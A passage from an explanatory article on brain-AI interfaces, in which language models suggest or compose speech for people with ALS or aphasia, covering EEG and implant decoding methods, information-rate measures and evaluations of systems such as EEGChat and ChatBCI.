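# Brain-AI interfaces: language-model agents in brain-computer interfaces for communication

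## What a brain-AI interface is

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into text, speech or commands without using muscles. A brain-AI interface (BAI) is a BCI in which an AI agent, usually a large language model, supplies part of the output that the user did not specify through the brain signal. Researchers are developing BAIs mainly for people who can no longer speak or find words.

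Žák and Grosse-Wentrup (2025), in *Auditory Conversational BAI*, give the example of a phone call to a restaurant. The person who answers says, "Hello, this is Pizzeria Romano, how can I help you?" A language model writes some keywords, including "Menu", "Hours", "Order" and "Reserve". The system shows them to the user, who concentrates on "Reserve", and software identifies that keyword from the user's brain responses. The language model then turns the keyword into a sentence, which a synthetic voice reads out: "Hello, I would like to make a reservation." If those four keywords were the whole list, the user's choice carried at most two bits of information, and the system turned it into eight spoken words.

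### From brain signal to command

*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of an ordinary BCI. Sensors record brain activity. The raw signal is weak and contains noise, some of it from the user's own muscles, so software filters it. Feature extraction then reduces the recording to the few measurements that differ between intentions, such as signal strength at a particular frequency. In the next stage, neural decoding, a machine-learning model trained on recordings with known intentions maps those measurements to a command. A device carries out the command, and the user sees or hears the result, so they can correct mistakes and learn to control the system better.

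The international standard *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC, 2025) uses the term "processing unit" for the component that extracts features and translates them into commands. In an ordinary BCI, the command is the whole message, so a user who selects the letter R gets an R. A BAI instead passes the command to the agent, which adds to it.

How much detail the decoder receives depends largely on where the electrodes sit. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from the scalp. It needs no surgery, but it gives only a rough picture of where in the brain a signal comes from, and muscle movements easily contaminate the recording. Implants record far more detail. According to *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, arrays of tiny electrodes in the cortex can register single neurons firing.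 These arrays require an operation through the skull, with a small risk of infection and tissue damage, and their decoders typically need frequent recalibration. The clinicians' review *Brain-computer interface* describes an array with 96 electrodes, which surgeons first implanted in a patient in 2004, and a less invasive device, a stent with 16 electrodes that reaches the motor area through a large vein. Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who appears in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* as participant T15, has four arrays of 64 electrodes each.

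Implants are now moving from the laboratory toward clinical use. China's regulator cleared an invasive BCI for clinical use in March 2026, which *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) describes as the first such clearance in the world. In November the US Food and Drug Administration gave Neuralink permission for a pivotal trial in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Evidence on safety is still limited. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up, which make it hard to compare types of implant.

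The choice of electrodes in a BAI also affects how much the agent has to do. Scalp electrodes provide too little information to spell out a sentence at conversational speed, so the agent has to supply most of the words. A good implant can provide a draft of the full sentence, which the agent may only need to edit lightly.

BCIs also differ in what the user has to do. An active BCI requires people to change their brain activity on purpose, for example by imagining a hand movement or trying to speak. A reactive BCI presents stimuli, such as flashing boxes or sounds, and infers the user's choice from the brain's response to the one they attend to. A passive BCI monitors the user's mental state without requiring them to do anything. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* points out that only active and reactive BCIs let people act intentionally. A passive BCI might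 detect that someone is tired, for example, without that person choosing to communicate it.

The restaurant call uses a reactive BCI. This type of BCI suits a language model well because the model can write any options that fit the conversation without changing the decoder's task, which is to identify the box the user was attending to.

### What the agent adds

*A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (Meunier, Žák and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term brain-AI interface (BAI) for a BCI that uses AI to replace parts of the mental processing between an intention and an action. The user supplies the "high-level intention", and a pre-trained agent fills in the "low-level details". Meunier and colleagues defend this division by comparing it with ordinary speech, in which people control what they say but choose their exact words largely automatically. They also point to robotic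 arms, where BCI users already indicate what they want and leave details of the movement to software.

The comparison with speech is imperfect because a speaker's automatic word choices draw on their own memory and opinions, while a language model's draw on other people's text. It is also unclear which choices are details that can be left to the model. In the call to the pizzeria, it hardly matters whether the voice says "I would like to" or "Could I", but the number of guests does matter. If the model added "for two" because many callers want a table for two, it would be making a decision that belongs to the user.

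Meunier and colleagues divide a BAI into four components:

- **Contextual input** gives the system information about the situation. In a phone call this is a transcript of what the other person said.
- **Cognitive probing** is the way the system asks the user what they want, for instance by showing keywords.
- **Intention decoding** infers the user's answer from the brain recording.
- **Action generation** produces the sentence, or another action, that best matches the decoded intention.

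Intention decoding includes all of an ordinary BCI's signal processing. Meunier and colleagues would ideally decode intentions directly, without keywords. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the brain represents a concept in the early stages of language processing, or whether a decoder could recover it in people with aphasia. Their prototype, EEGChat, therefore offers written options. Five healthy volunteers used it to hold simulated phone calls.

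The agent in such a system is usually a large language model: a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply made of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on is therefore a product:

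P(reply | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

A reply can score well on this measure and still be the opposite of what the user thinks. Meunier and colleagues give the example of the question "How is the weather today?" A model might answer that it is nice and sunny, or that it is cold and cloudy. Both answers are fluent and plausible, and the question alone does not determine which one the user would give. A BAI needs a model that talks for its user, whereas chatbots are built to talk with people. Better models write better sentences and follow instructions more closely, but they still have to guess or leave out whatever the user did not supply.

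### Whom the design is meant to help

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) kills the nerve cells that control the muscles. Many people with ALS eventually cannot speak, but they usually know what they want to say and can try to say it, and a BCI can decode the attempt. There are exceptions. In *Alzheimer's Disease Co‐Pathology and Cognitive Impairment in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, Kasper, Lehto and colleagues (2026) studied 192 people with ALS, 15% of whom also had frontotemporal dementia. Among those who took a standard screening test, 13.2% had a language deficit, and 35.4% did poorly on verbal fluency, the ability to come up with words quickly.

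Stroke often causes aphasia, an impairment in producing or understanding language. *Post-stroke aphasia rehabilitation using an adapted visual P300 brain-computer interface training* reports that 21 to 38% of stroke survivors have aphasia and that it becomes chronic in about a third of patients. Decoding attempted speech may not work for these people, because speech BCIs mostly record from frontal areas that control speech movements, and the strokes that cause aphasia often destroy those areas.

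Prakash, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding speech intent from non-frontal cortical areas*, note that people with nonfluent aphasia, who speak in sparse and broken sentences, generally do have a meaning they want to express. They also far outnumber people with locked-in syndrome, the almost complete paralysis that most speech BCIs have targeted. Prakash and colleagues looked for a usable signal further back in the brain. They recorded from nine surgical patients, none with a speech deficit, and tried to distinguish the moment just before speech from silence. Their decoder's mean accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a BCI might one day detect when someone with frontal damage wants to speak, though detecting what they want to say is much harder.

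*Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* suggests decoding imagined speech instead of attempted speech for people with this kind of damage. That might help someone who can still form words silently, but it would not obviously help the people Meunier and colleagues have in mind, who struggle to come up with words at all.

A BAI requires less of the user, who only has to recognize a suitable keyword, which should be easier than producing one. But aphasia can also impair comprehension, and the user has to read a screen full of keywords. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), a study of AI in assistive communication, participants with aphasia described the strain of processing large amounts of language. One had wanted to meet on Wednesday but ended up saying Monday. Another said that after repeated failures to make himself understood, he would give up, or agree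 with people even when that was not what he meant. Someone in his position might accept a wrong sentence from a machine for the same reason. EEGChat was tested on healthy volunteers, so the experiment could not show whether this happens, and the case for BAIs in aphasia rests for now more on the reasoning than on that experiment.

### How much the agent decides

BAIs vary a great deal in how much they leave to the agent. Suppose a user wants to say "I need my glasses." The agent could be involved in any of these ways:

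| Agent's task | What it receives | What might come out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking decoded candidates | "I need my glasses" and "I need my classes" | "I need my glasses" |
| Suggesting options | "I need my g" | A list with "glasses", "gloves" and "garden" |
| Rewriting text | "I need my classes" | "Please hand me my glasses" |
| Composing a sentence | The keyword "Glasses" | "Could you bring me my reading glasses?" |
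| Acting | The keyword "Glasses" | An order for a new pair |

Ranking, or rescoring, gives the agent the least freedom because it can only choose among sentences that the neural decoder has already produced, though it can still choose the wrong one. With suggestions, the user makes the final choice. *MindChat* (2025), for example, presents an EEG-controlled keyboard on which a language model offers five words and two full sentences after each selection, and the user can accept one or keep typing.

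Unlike ranking, free rewriting lets the model replace the decoded text with anything it rates as likely. In composing, or expansion, the model works from even less, often a single keyword and the conversation so far. An agent that acts does more than produce text, and its mistakes may be harder to undo than a wrong sentence. Chen and colleagues want the field to move in this direction, with agents as active partners, and call the approach Brain-Agent Collaboration.

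The order of the table is only a rough guide to how much control the user keeps. A suggested sentence may contain as much of the model's wording as a composed one, but the user sees the suggested one before it is used. *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person account of using a personalized AI communication aid, even favours keywords over open-ended continuations in one respect, because a keyword the user chose gives the model something it has to build from, while a continuation may take any direction. This advantage is smaller if the model also wrote the keywords.

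*Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026) describes a design in which a language model combines decoded brain activity with the user's medical history, personal writings and surroundings. The added context could make the output sound much more like the user. However, it also means that less of the message has to come from the user at the moment of speaking, and the paper warns of an "erosion" of the user's agency.

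A listener cannot tell any of this from the finished sentence. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that even when a system decodes language directly, its text output may be a word-for-word transcription, a choice from a set of candidates or a reconstruction of the general meaning. An accuracy figure means something different for each kind of output.

Any of these systems should be judged by how often its output matches what the user meant and by whether the user can notice and stop a wrong output. Intent drift occurs when the language model changes the user's meaning, and a listener can't tell from a fluent sentence that this has happened. If 90 of every 100 sentences are right and the user catches half of the others, five wrong sentences still go out in the user's name. A better decoder or language model can reduce the original ten errors, but to catch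 those that remain, the user has to read or hear each sentence, judge it, and send a rejection if it is wrong, possibly through the same slow and noisy brain signal.

Chen and colleagues take seriously the objection that this turns users into supervisors of their own communication aid. They answer in part that the agent should indicate how confident it is and ask when it is unsure. That seems partly right, though each extra question requires another selection from the user.

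## How a reactive interface detects the user's choice

A reactive BCI detects evoked potentials, small voltage changes in the brain that follow a stimulus such as a flash or a sound. The system presents each option with its own pattern of stimuli and checks which pattern appears in the user's EEG. Most of these systems are visual and use one of three kinds of pattern.

### P300: flashing rows and columns

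The P300 is a rise in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that is both rare and relevant to what the person is doing. *Brain-computer interface* describes how Farwell and Donchin used it to build a speller in 1988. Their screen showed a 6 × 6 grid of letters and commands, whose rows and columns lit up in random order while the user attended to one letter. Only one row and one column contain that letter, so only two of every twelve flashes are relevant to the user and evoke a P300.

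Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh (2024), in *ChatBCI*, describe a newer version with 40 keys in five rows and eight columns. In one round, each of the 13 rows and columns flashes once. After each flash, a classifier trained on the user's own recordings scores the next 700 milliseconds of EEG for how much they look like a P300. A single score is unreliable, because the P300 is small next to the rest of the brain's electrical activity. The system therefore runs eight rounds and adds up the scores for each row and column:

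Sᵢ = sᵢ(1) + sᵢ(2) + … + sᵢ(8)

Here sᵢ(r) is the score of row or column i in round r. The system selects the key where the highest-scoring row and column cross. Adding scores across rounds helps because the P300 recurs in every round while the noise varies. If the noise is independent between rounds, adding eight rounds makes the expected gap between the right row and a wrong one eight times as large, but the noise only √8 (about 2.8) times as large.

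Each flash and the gap after it last 140 milliseconds, so a round of 13 flashes takes 1.82 seconds. With a one-second pause per round and two seconds after the selection, choosing one key takes 24.56 seconds. Seven healthy volunteers who spelled letter by letter selected correctly 78% of the time on average. To fix a wrong letter, they had to delete it and select again, which took another 49 seconds if both selections worked.

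### Steady-state potentials: a frequency for each option

When someone looks at a light that flickers at a constant rate, their visual cortex responds at the same rate and at multiples of it, a response called the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). *Beyond Flickering* (Scheppink, Thielen and colleagues, 2026) used four boxes that flickered at 9, 10, 11.25 and 12 Hz. The decoder stored each user's average response to each box and selected the box whose stored response correlated best with the new EEG.

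All the boxes flicker at once, so the user doesn't have to wait for the right row's turn. But fitting many options on one screen is difficult. A monitor that redraws 60 times a second can change a box only when it redraws, so it can flicker a box at exactly 10 or 12 Hz but can only approximate 11 Hz. Meunier and colleagues decided against steady-state potentials for EEGChat partly because they scale poorly to many options.

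### Code-modulated potentials: a sequence for each option

EEGChat uses code-modulated visual evoked potentials (c-VEPs). Each box flashes on and off in a sequence of 31 frames, each 50 milliseconds long, that looks random to the user but is given to the decoder in advance. All ten boxes (six keywords and four fixed commands, such as "More" and "Finished") use the same sequence, but each starts at a different point in it. Engineers designed this kind of sequence so that it hardly resembles a shifted copy of itself. The two match in 15 of the 31 frames, about as many as chance would give.

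The decoder works as follows:

1. Six electrodes at the back of the head record EEG while all ten boxes flash.
2. For each frame, a neural network takes 250 milliseconds of EEG, starting when the frame appears, and labels the frame "on" or "off". The label is its estimate of whether the attended box was lit.
3. After 16 frames, the software starts comparing the labels with the ten known sequences. It looks at the most recent frames, up to 31 of them, and works out for each box the share that match.
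4. If one box reaches 0.8 while all the others stay below 0.6, the software selects it and the flashing stops. Otherwise it waits for the next frame and compares again.

The interface can decide after about one second at the earliest, because it needs 800 milliseconds to show 16 frames and another 200 to record the rest of the last frame's EEG. With a full window of 31 frames, the winning box must match at least 25, and no other box may match more than 18. If the network labels 85% of frames correctly, the attended box matches about 26 frames and each of the others about 15, which satisfies the rule. If it labels only 70% correctly, the attended box matches about 22, and the flashing usually continues.

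This probably explains much of the difference between the five volunteers, whose average selection times ranged from 2.23 to 9.69 seconds. Four of them completed all six phone tasks. The slowest volunteer failed two, one because the decoder selected "Finished" too early and the other because of a wrong option that the volunteer could not correct. Meunier and colleagues had expected trouble with "Finished", which ends the call, so for that box alone they required the decoder to meet the thresholds on ten frames in total.

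A c-VEP decoder needs some training for each user. EEGChat's volunteers made at least seven practice selections, which comes to about 76 seconds of flashing. That is short for a BCI. *Neurophysiological screening of individual variability for robust decoding in c-VEP-based BCI* mentions calibration times of up to 40 minutes.

Scheppink and colleagues compared flicker with a gentler stimulus, in which the boxes grow and shrink between half and full size. Nineteen young adults used four methods, each with four boxes and the same type of decoder:

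| Stimulus | Accuracy | Average selection time |
|---|---|---|
| Code-modulated flicker | 97.81% | 1.15 s |
| Steady-state flicker | 93.42% | 1.94 s |
| Code-modulated motion | 85.67% | 2.61 s |
| Steady-state motion | 64.91% | 4.18 s |

Code-modulated stimuli did better than steady-state ones in both forms. Participants showed no clear preference for motion, which was supposed to be more comfortable. They rated each stimulus after a short training block, so a difference might still appear over a day of use. *Deep Learning Architectures for Code-Modulated Visual Evoked Potentials Detection* (Nair and Cecotti, 2025) reported a similar accuracy, 96.89%, with a newer kind of network in 13 healthy adults. But only one target flickered at a time, so there was no interference from neighbouring boxes.

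### How much one selection tells the agent

Researchers usually measure the information in a selection with this formula:

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))

N is the number of options and P is the probability that the decoder picks the right one. The term log₂N is the number of bits an error-free choice would convey. The other two terms are negative. They subtract the uncertainty that errors leave behind: whether the selection was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other options the user meant. For ten options and 90% accuracy:

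B ≈ 3.322 − 0.137 − 0.649 ≈ 2.54 bits

So one error in ten removes almost a quarter of the information. Adding options recovers little of this, because doubling their number adds at most one bit per selection and requires smaller boxes. Nagel and Spüler (2019), in *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection*, tested ten healthy people on a speller with random flashing patterns. When they replaced 32 large keys with 55 keys, most of them smaller, the average rate fell from 122.7 to 109.1 bits per minute.

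The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. In EEGChat, 48% of the keywords users selected were among the first two on the list. A choice the model could partly predict conveys less information than the formula gives.

Multiplying B by the number of selections per minute gives the information transfer rate. This rate is a reasonable way to compare decoders, but it can mislead when a language model is involved. Hong and colleagues also multiply by the average number of characters per selection, so a suggested word counts for more than a letter. Their average rises from 6.72 bits per minute without suggestions to 20.09 with them, even though the brain signal carries no more information. By the same calculation, a single selection of "Reserve" in the call to the pizzeria would count as more than 100 bits because the resulting sentence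 has 42 characters, although at 90% accuracy the user supplied at most 2.5 bits.

### When to stop collecting evidence

Every reactive BCI needs a rule for when to stop collecting EEG and make a selection. EEGChat uses the same threshold, 0.8, after 16 frames as after 31, but reaching it after 16 is weaker evidence. If the network's labels were independent coin tosses, any given box would match at least 13 of 16 frames about 1% of the time, and at least 25 of 31 frames about 0.04% of the time. Real labels are not independent, because neighbouring frames share some of their EEG, but deciding early is still riskier.

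The information transfer rate is a poor guide for setting the threshold. With ten options, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% increases B from 2.54 to 3.21 bits (27%). If the extra accuracy makes each selection take 50% longer, the rate falls even though errors are ten times rarer. Errors may not matter much in a speller, where each one affects a single letter, but in a BAI the agent builds a whole sentence on the wrong keyword, so a slower, stricter setting is usually better.

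Systems also differ in what they do when time runs out. EEGChat stops flashing after 10.85 seconds and selects the best match, however poor. The slowest volunteer often reached this limit, so a good share of that person's selections were the decoder's best guesses. P300 spellers tend to do the same. The speller in *Adaptive P300-Based Brain-Computer Interface for Attention Training* picks the most probable row and column even when the probability is below 50%.

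Scheppink and colleagues' decoder compares the two best-matching boxes every 0.05 seconds and selects the leader only if its correlation with the EEG is higher by a set margin, normally 0.3. If no box has a sufficient lead after 9.3 seconds, the decoder returns "no decision". For a BAI this seems clearly better than a forced choice, because trying again takes the user only about ten seconds, while a wrong guess can express something they didn't mean.

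### When the user isn't choosing anything

People look away, rest, or stop to think about what to say. A BCI that cannot recognise these pauses turns whatever the EEG contains into a selection. Researchers call this the "Midas touch" problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold, including his food.

Nagel and Spüler's speller selects a key only when the match between the EEG and that key's pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Otherwise it keeps waiting, with no time limit. To set the threshold for each user, they recorded two minutes of EEG while that person looked below the monitor, then chose a value at which nothing in the recording would have triggered a selection. In the test that followed, the ten participants ignored the speller for a total of 40 minutes, and it made three false selections, or 0.075 per minute. Nagel and Spüler calculated that a threshold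 tuned for speed would have raised the information transfer rate by 8%, to 132.4 bits per minute, but would also have raised false selections almost 200-fold, to 14.4 per minute.

At a rate of 0.075 per minute, the system would make about 36 unintended selections if the boxes flashed for eight hours while the user ignored them. A conversational BAI can avoid most of these by flashing the boxes only after someone has asked a question.

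The test also covered only the easier kinds of inattention, in which participants looked down or to the left, closed their eyes, or faced a covered monitor. None of them looked at a flashing box without wanting to select it, which is what users do while they are still reading the options or deciding. The visual response to the box would be much the same whether or not the user wanted to select it. EEGChat addresses this by giving users time to read before the flashing starts. Once it starts, though, EEGChat forces a choice, so a user who does nothing will still "say" something within 11 seconds. Even the "None" option has to be selected like any other.

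Nagel and Spüler suggest adding a box that switches the system to a stricter threshold, so that users can rest without triggering anything. In *Asynchronous c-VEP communication tools* (Gembler, Benda and colleagues, 2020), all 58 users managed to control code-modulated spellers that also allowed for an idle state.

### Eyes, attention and fatigue

Visual BCIs work best when the user looks straight at the chosen box. Nagel and Spüler quote Erich Sutter, who proposed this type of interface in 1984, describing it as a "gaze-controlled keyboard". But people who can move their eyes well are usually better off with an eye tracker, as *(C)overt attention and visual speller design in an ERP-based brain-computer interface* acknowledges. The people who most need an alternative are those with impaired eye movements. People in the last stages of ALS usually have this impairment, as Marchetti and Priftis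 (2014) point out in *Effectiveness of the P3-speller in brain–computer interfaces for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients*.

It is possible to attend to something without looking at it, but the signal is weaker. Van Den Kerchove, Meunier and colleagues (2025), in *Visual ERP-based brain–computer interface use*, studied seven people with physical disabilities who also had trouble controlling their gaze. One had ALS, three had Friedreich's ataxia, and three were recovering from locked-in syndrome after a stroke. Six circles on a screen briefly grew in random order, and the participants counted how often one of them did so. The researchers decoded the recordings afterwards, using up to ten repetitions, and counted how many people reached 80% accuracy:

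- Six did when they tried to look at the circle they were counting.
- Five did when they could look wherever they liked.
- Two did when they tried to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and they needed nine and ten repetitions.

The last figure may make attention without gaze look less effective than it is. Van Den Kerchove and colleagues suspect that keeping the eyes on the centre is itself demanding. One woman preferred to rest her gaze near the middle when she was free to choose, and the decoder then reached 80% after three repetitions, but it never reached that level when she had to fixate on the centre.

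In *SSVEP BCI and Eye Tracking Use by Individuals With Late-Stage ALS*, Peters, Bedrick and colleagues (2020) tested a speller with two men who had drooping eyelids and other visual problems. The speller divides the letters among four boxes, each next to a flickering light. It reshuffles the letters after each response and repeats the process until one letter has a probability above 85%. One man could not type a single correct character with commercial eye-tracking software but reached 89% accuracy with the BCI in his best session. The other reached 100% in his best session. Both men's results varied widely between sessions, which is a problem for someone who depends on the device to speak.

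Other results in patients are mixed. In *A Comparison of Two Spelling Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Combaz, Chatelle and colleagues, 2013), seven people with incomplete locked-in syndrome tried a P300 speller and a steady-state one, and all seven reached at least 70% accuracy with at least one of them. *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces for Communication and Rehabilitation of People with Motor Impairment* cites a meta-analysis that put the accuracy of P300 spellers in ALS at about 74%, well below the 90% it gives as acceptable for this group. With ten options, 74% accuracy conveys about 1.7 bits per selection, half of what an error-free choice would. Still, *Brain-computer interface* describes a project in which people with ALS used P300 spellers at home for over a year, and patients and caregivers reported that the benefits outweighed the burden.

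Besides controlling their eyes, users have to concentrate on one box while everything around it flashes, and ALS can impair attention. *On the Relationship Between Attention Processing and P300-Based Brain Computer Interface Control* found that people with ALS were worse than healthy controls at spotting a target in a rapid stream of images. The same researchers had earlier linked this ability to performance with a P300 speller. Fatigue affects healthy users too. One of Hong and colleagues' volunteers spent 40 minutes and 65 selections on a 28-character sentence and lost concentration before finishing it. In EEGChat's survey, one of the five volunteers, who also made the fastest selections, strongly agreed that the flicker strained their eyes.

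### Choosing by ear

Žák and Grosse-Wentrup propose auditory intention decoding, which would not need a screen. The system would add spoken options to the other person's question. After "How can I help you?" the user would hear "Can I take your order, reserve a table, or show you the menu?", and the decoder would look for the brain's response to the option the user wanted. The user would not have to deliberately select anything.

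The feasibility study tested only the decoding, using three-digit numbers instead of words. In each trial, the participant learned a target number and then heard three numbers, one of which was the target. Ten people completed 160 trials each. A neural network classified each spoken number as target or non-target from about two seconds of EEG around it. The network performed significantly above chance for seven of the ten participants, with mean accuracies between 0.6 and 0.7.

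Those accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because two-thirds of the numbers were non-targets. A program that ignored the EEG and always answered "non-target" would score 0.67 without ever finding the user's choice. An accuracy of 0.6 can still be statistically significant. A classifier that labeled a random third of the numbers as targets would be right only 56% of the time, and Žák and Grosse-Wentrup tested significance with a permutation test, which accounts for the uneven split. The result is therefore evidence that the EEG contains some information about the expected number, but the classifier is still far from reliably picking one option out of three.

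Real options would probably be harder to decode. The participants knew exactly which number to listen for. A user on the phone would have to understand each new phrase and compare it with what they wanted, so the response might come later and at less regular times.

The standard remedy for a weak signal is to repeat the options, but Žák and Grosse-Wentrup concede that this conflicts with the seamless conversation they have in mind. A row of letters flashes in a fraction of a second, but a spoken option takes much longer. Their decoder uses the 1.85 seconds after each number begins, so three options that don't overlap take at least 5.5 seconds. Eight rounds, as in Hong and colleagues' speller, would take 44 seconds, while someone at the pizzeria waited on the line.

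## How the language model decides which options to offer

A reactive BCI can only detect a choice among the options it presents. A fixed grid of letters lets the user spell anything, but slowly. When a language model fills some of the keys with words and phrases, it affects whether a message takes seconds or minutes to write.

### From partial text to a new list

ChatBCI, the P300 speller with 40 keys, reserves ten of them for suggestions, five on each side of the letters. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a user who wants to write "I would like to have water" has spelled "I WOULD". The software sends two messages to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that runs on remote servers. The first explains the task, the number of suggestions to return and the format. The second contains the text so far. GPT-3.5 returns a single string, which the software splits into words and places on the ten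 keys. One of them is "LIKE", which takes one selection and about 25 seconds to choose. Spelling the four letters and a space would take five selections and about two minutes.

The software sends GPT-3.5 the same prompt whether or not the last word is finished. After "I WANT TO B", GPT-3.5 suggests words such as "BE" and "BUY", and after a finished word it suggests the next one. When the user chooses a word, the software always replaces whatever follows the last space with that word and adds a new space, so a user who has spelled "WOULD" letter by letter has to add a space before choosing "LIKE", or "LIKE" will replace "WOULD". Whenever the user adds or deletes something, the software sends a new query and refreshes the suggestions.

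Hong and colleagues show how the whole sentence might take ten selections: the letter I, a space, W, "WOULD", "LIKE", "TO", H, "HAVE", W and "WATER". The sentence has 26 characters, including spaces. Keystroke savings are the share of selections that the suggestions make unnecessary:

(26 − 10)/26 × 100 ≈ 61.5%

A speller that only completes words needs at least two selections per word, one for the first letter and one for the completion. For these six words, that means 12 selections, a saving of 54%. Perfect next-word prediction would need six selections and save 77%. To save more, the system has to offer options longer than a word.

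### Words, phrases and answers

Spellers and conversational systems offer four main kinds of option:

| Kind of option | What the model works from | Example | Selections needed at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word completion | "I want to b" | "buy" | Two per word |
| Next-word prediction | "I would" | "like" | One per word |
| Whole phrase | The text and conversation so far | "Give me water" | One per phrase |
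| Short answer | The other person's question | "Reserve" | One per reply |

Longer options save more selections but are less likely to match the user's intended wording. A list of ten words has a good chance of including the next word of an ordinary sentence, but a list of ten sentences will rarely include the exact one the user had in mind. Longer options therefore work best for users who will accept a different wording. MindChat, the EEG-controlled keyboard, suggests five words and two sentences, so the user can choose at each step whether to accept a single word or a whole sentence.

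The model can offer short answers, such as EEGChat's keywords, without the user writing anything first. But its only input is then a transcript of what the other person said, so a transcription error can make the whole list useless before the user chooses.

The most probable options don't always make the best list, because several of them can mean the same thing. Suppose someone asks "Would you like some tea?" and a model gives "Yes, please" a probability of 30%, "Yes, thanks" 20%, "Yes" 15%, "No, thank you" 12% and "Coffee, please" 8%. The three most probable replies all accept the tea, and together they cover 65% of what the user might mean. A list with one "yes", the "no" and the coffee would cover 85%. To get a list like that, the designer has to prompt the model for replies with different meanings or remove near-duplicates afterwards.

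Filtering can also exclude things people need to say. In *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026) simulated a speller with up to six word suggestions. Their software discarded duplicates, incomplete words and anything that wasn't purely alphabetic, then filled the empty places with an older word-completion method. These rules are sensible for prose, but they would never allow a time such as "2:30" as a suggestion.

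### What ChatBCI's participants wrote

Hong and colleagues tested ChatBCI in 2024 with seven healthy volunteers. In the first task, each volunteer picked a picture of an apple, water, a restroom or a phone and made up a sentence about it. They copied the sentence with ChatBCI's suggestions and then again letter by letter. With suggestions, the average time fell from 27.55 to 10.43 minutes, and the average typing speed rose from 0.97 to 2.76 characters a minute.

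Keystroke savings averaged 53%, but this measure counts only selections that moved the sentence forward. The seven participants made 117 selections with ChatBCI, of which 80 counted. Most of the other 37 were mistakes and corrections. Spelling the same 181 characters letter by letter without errors would take 181 selections, so the saving with all 117 counted is only 35%. Without suggestions, participants needed 306 selections, and against that total the saving is 62%. The 62% figure comes from the most realistic comparison, but it may somewhat favour ChatBCI because everyone did the letter-by-letter version second, when they may have been tired.

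Suggestions did not help everyone. One participant, whose selections were right only 72% of the time, needed 25 selections to write "I want some water" with ChatBCI and 23 without it. A wrong word can also take more work to undo than a wrong letter. If the user has typed W for "WATER" and the system selects "WANT", deleting the word also deletes the W, so fixing the error takes three selections instead of two.

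In the second task, participants improvised a sentence beginning with H. Hong and colleagues encouraged them to use as many suggestions as possible and avoid spelling. Keystroke savings rose to 81% and typing speed to 8.53 characters a minute. The fastest participant reached 11.24 characters a minute with a 14-word string that begins "Home decor magazine subscription trends design ideas". Another participant wrote "He has gone too far away now and he has returned."

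It's hard to imagine anyone setting out to say either of these things. The participants had no message to convey, so any suggestion that roughly fitted was good enough. Afterwards they reported how many selections had been wrong, which gave an average accuracy of 93%. This figure reflects only whether the decoder picked the key they wanted, so someone who settled for their second choice because the first was missing would have had no error to report.

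Long words raise the measured typing speed, as they do the information transfer rate, so a model that suggests wordy sentences scores higher even if a shorter sentence would have been enough.

Hong and colleagues argue that improvising is closer to daily life than copying, because people can usually make the same request in different words. This argument holds for someone who has a request to make. The improvised task measures how fast people can assemble text from suggestions, and that speed is probably close to the upper limit for this speller.

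### Exact words or the same meaning

Rutgers University, where Hong and colleagues developed ChatBCI, announced a faster system called ChatBCI-Assist in November 2026 (Targeted News Service, 2026). Its language model runs on the user's own computer, which helps with privacy, and it needs no internet connection. Antipov (2026) reports in *Тело обречено молчать, разум ещё может говорить. ИИ бросает вызов параличу* that the engineers trained the model further on examples of everyday communication by people with ALS. The model uses the conversation and what the user has already entered to suggest both words and phrases.

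*Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that ten healthy volunteers tested ChatBCI-Assist. They averaged 19.7 characters a minute when they had to reproduce a sentence exactly and 30.7 when they only had to preserve its meaning. The first speed was almost twice that of a system with dictionary-based suggestions and the second almost three times, which implies that the older system reached a little over ten characters a minute. Participants also found ChatBCI-Assist less tiring to use.

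The improvement over ChatBCI's 2.76 characters a minute may not all come from the language model, because ChatBCI-Assist can also make individual selections faster. It adapts the number of rounds of flashes to the evidence, while ChatBCI always ran eight. The difference between the two new results is easier to interpret. Allowing a different wording raised the speed by 56%, and Łysoń points out that this kind of gain does not come from reading the brain faster.

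The meaning-only task is a better test than improvising because the result can be compared with a target. But someone has to decide what counts as the same meaning. In Antipov's example, a user who wants to say "I'm thirsty" chooses "Give me some water". Most people would accept these as equivalent, and the message would probably get the user a drink. But it is a narrower request, and a user who wanted tea would have to send another message.

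An implant remains much faster than ChatBCI-Assist. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard. One paralysed participant reached 110 characters a minute, with a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words intended) of 1.6%. ChatBCI-Assist's results come only from healthy people, but the Rutgers engineers are planning trials with people who have ALS.

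### How much a better language model can help

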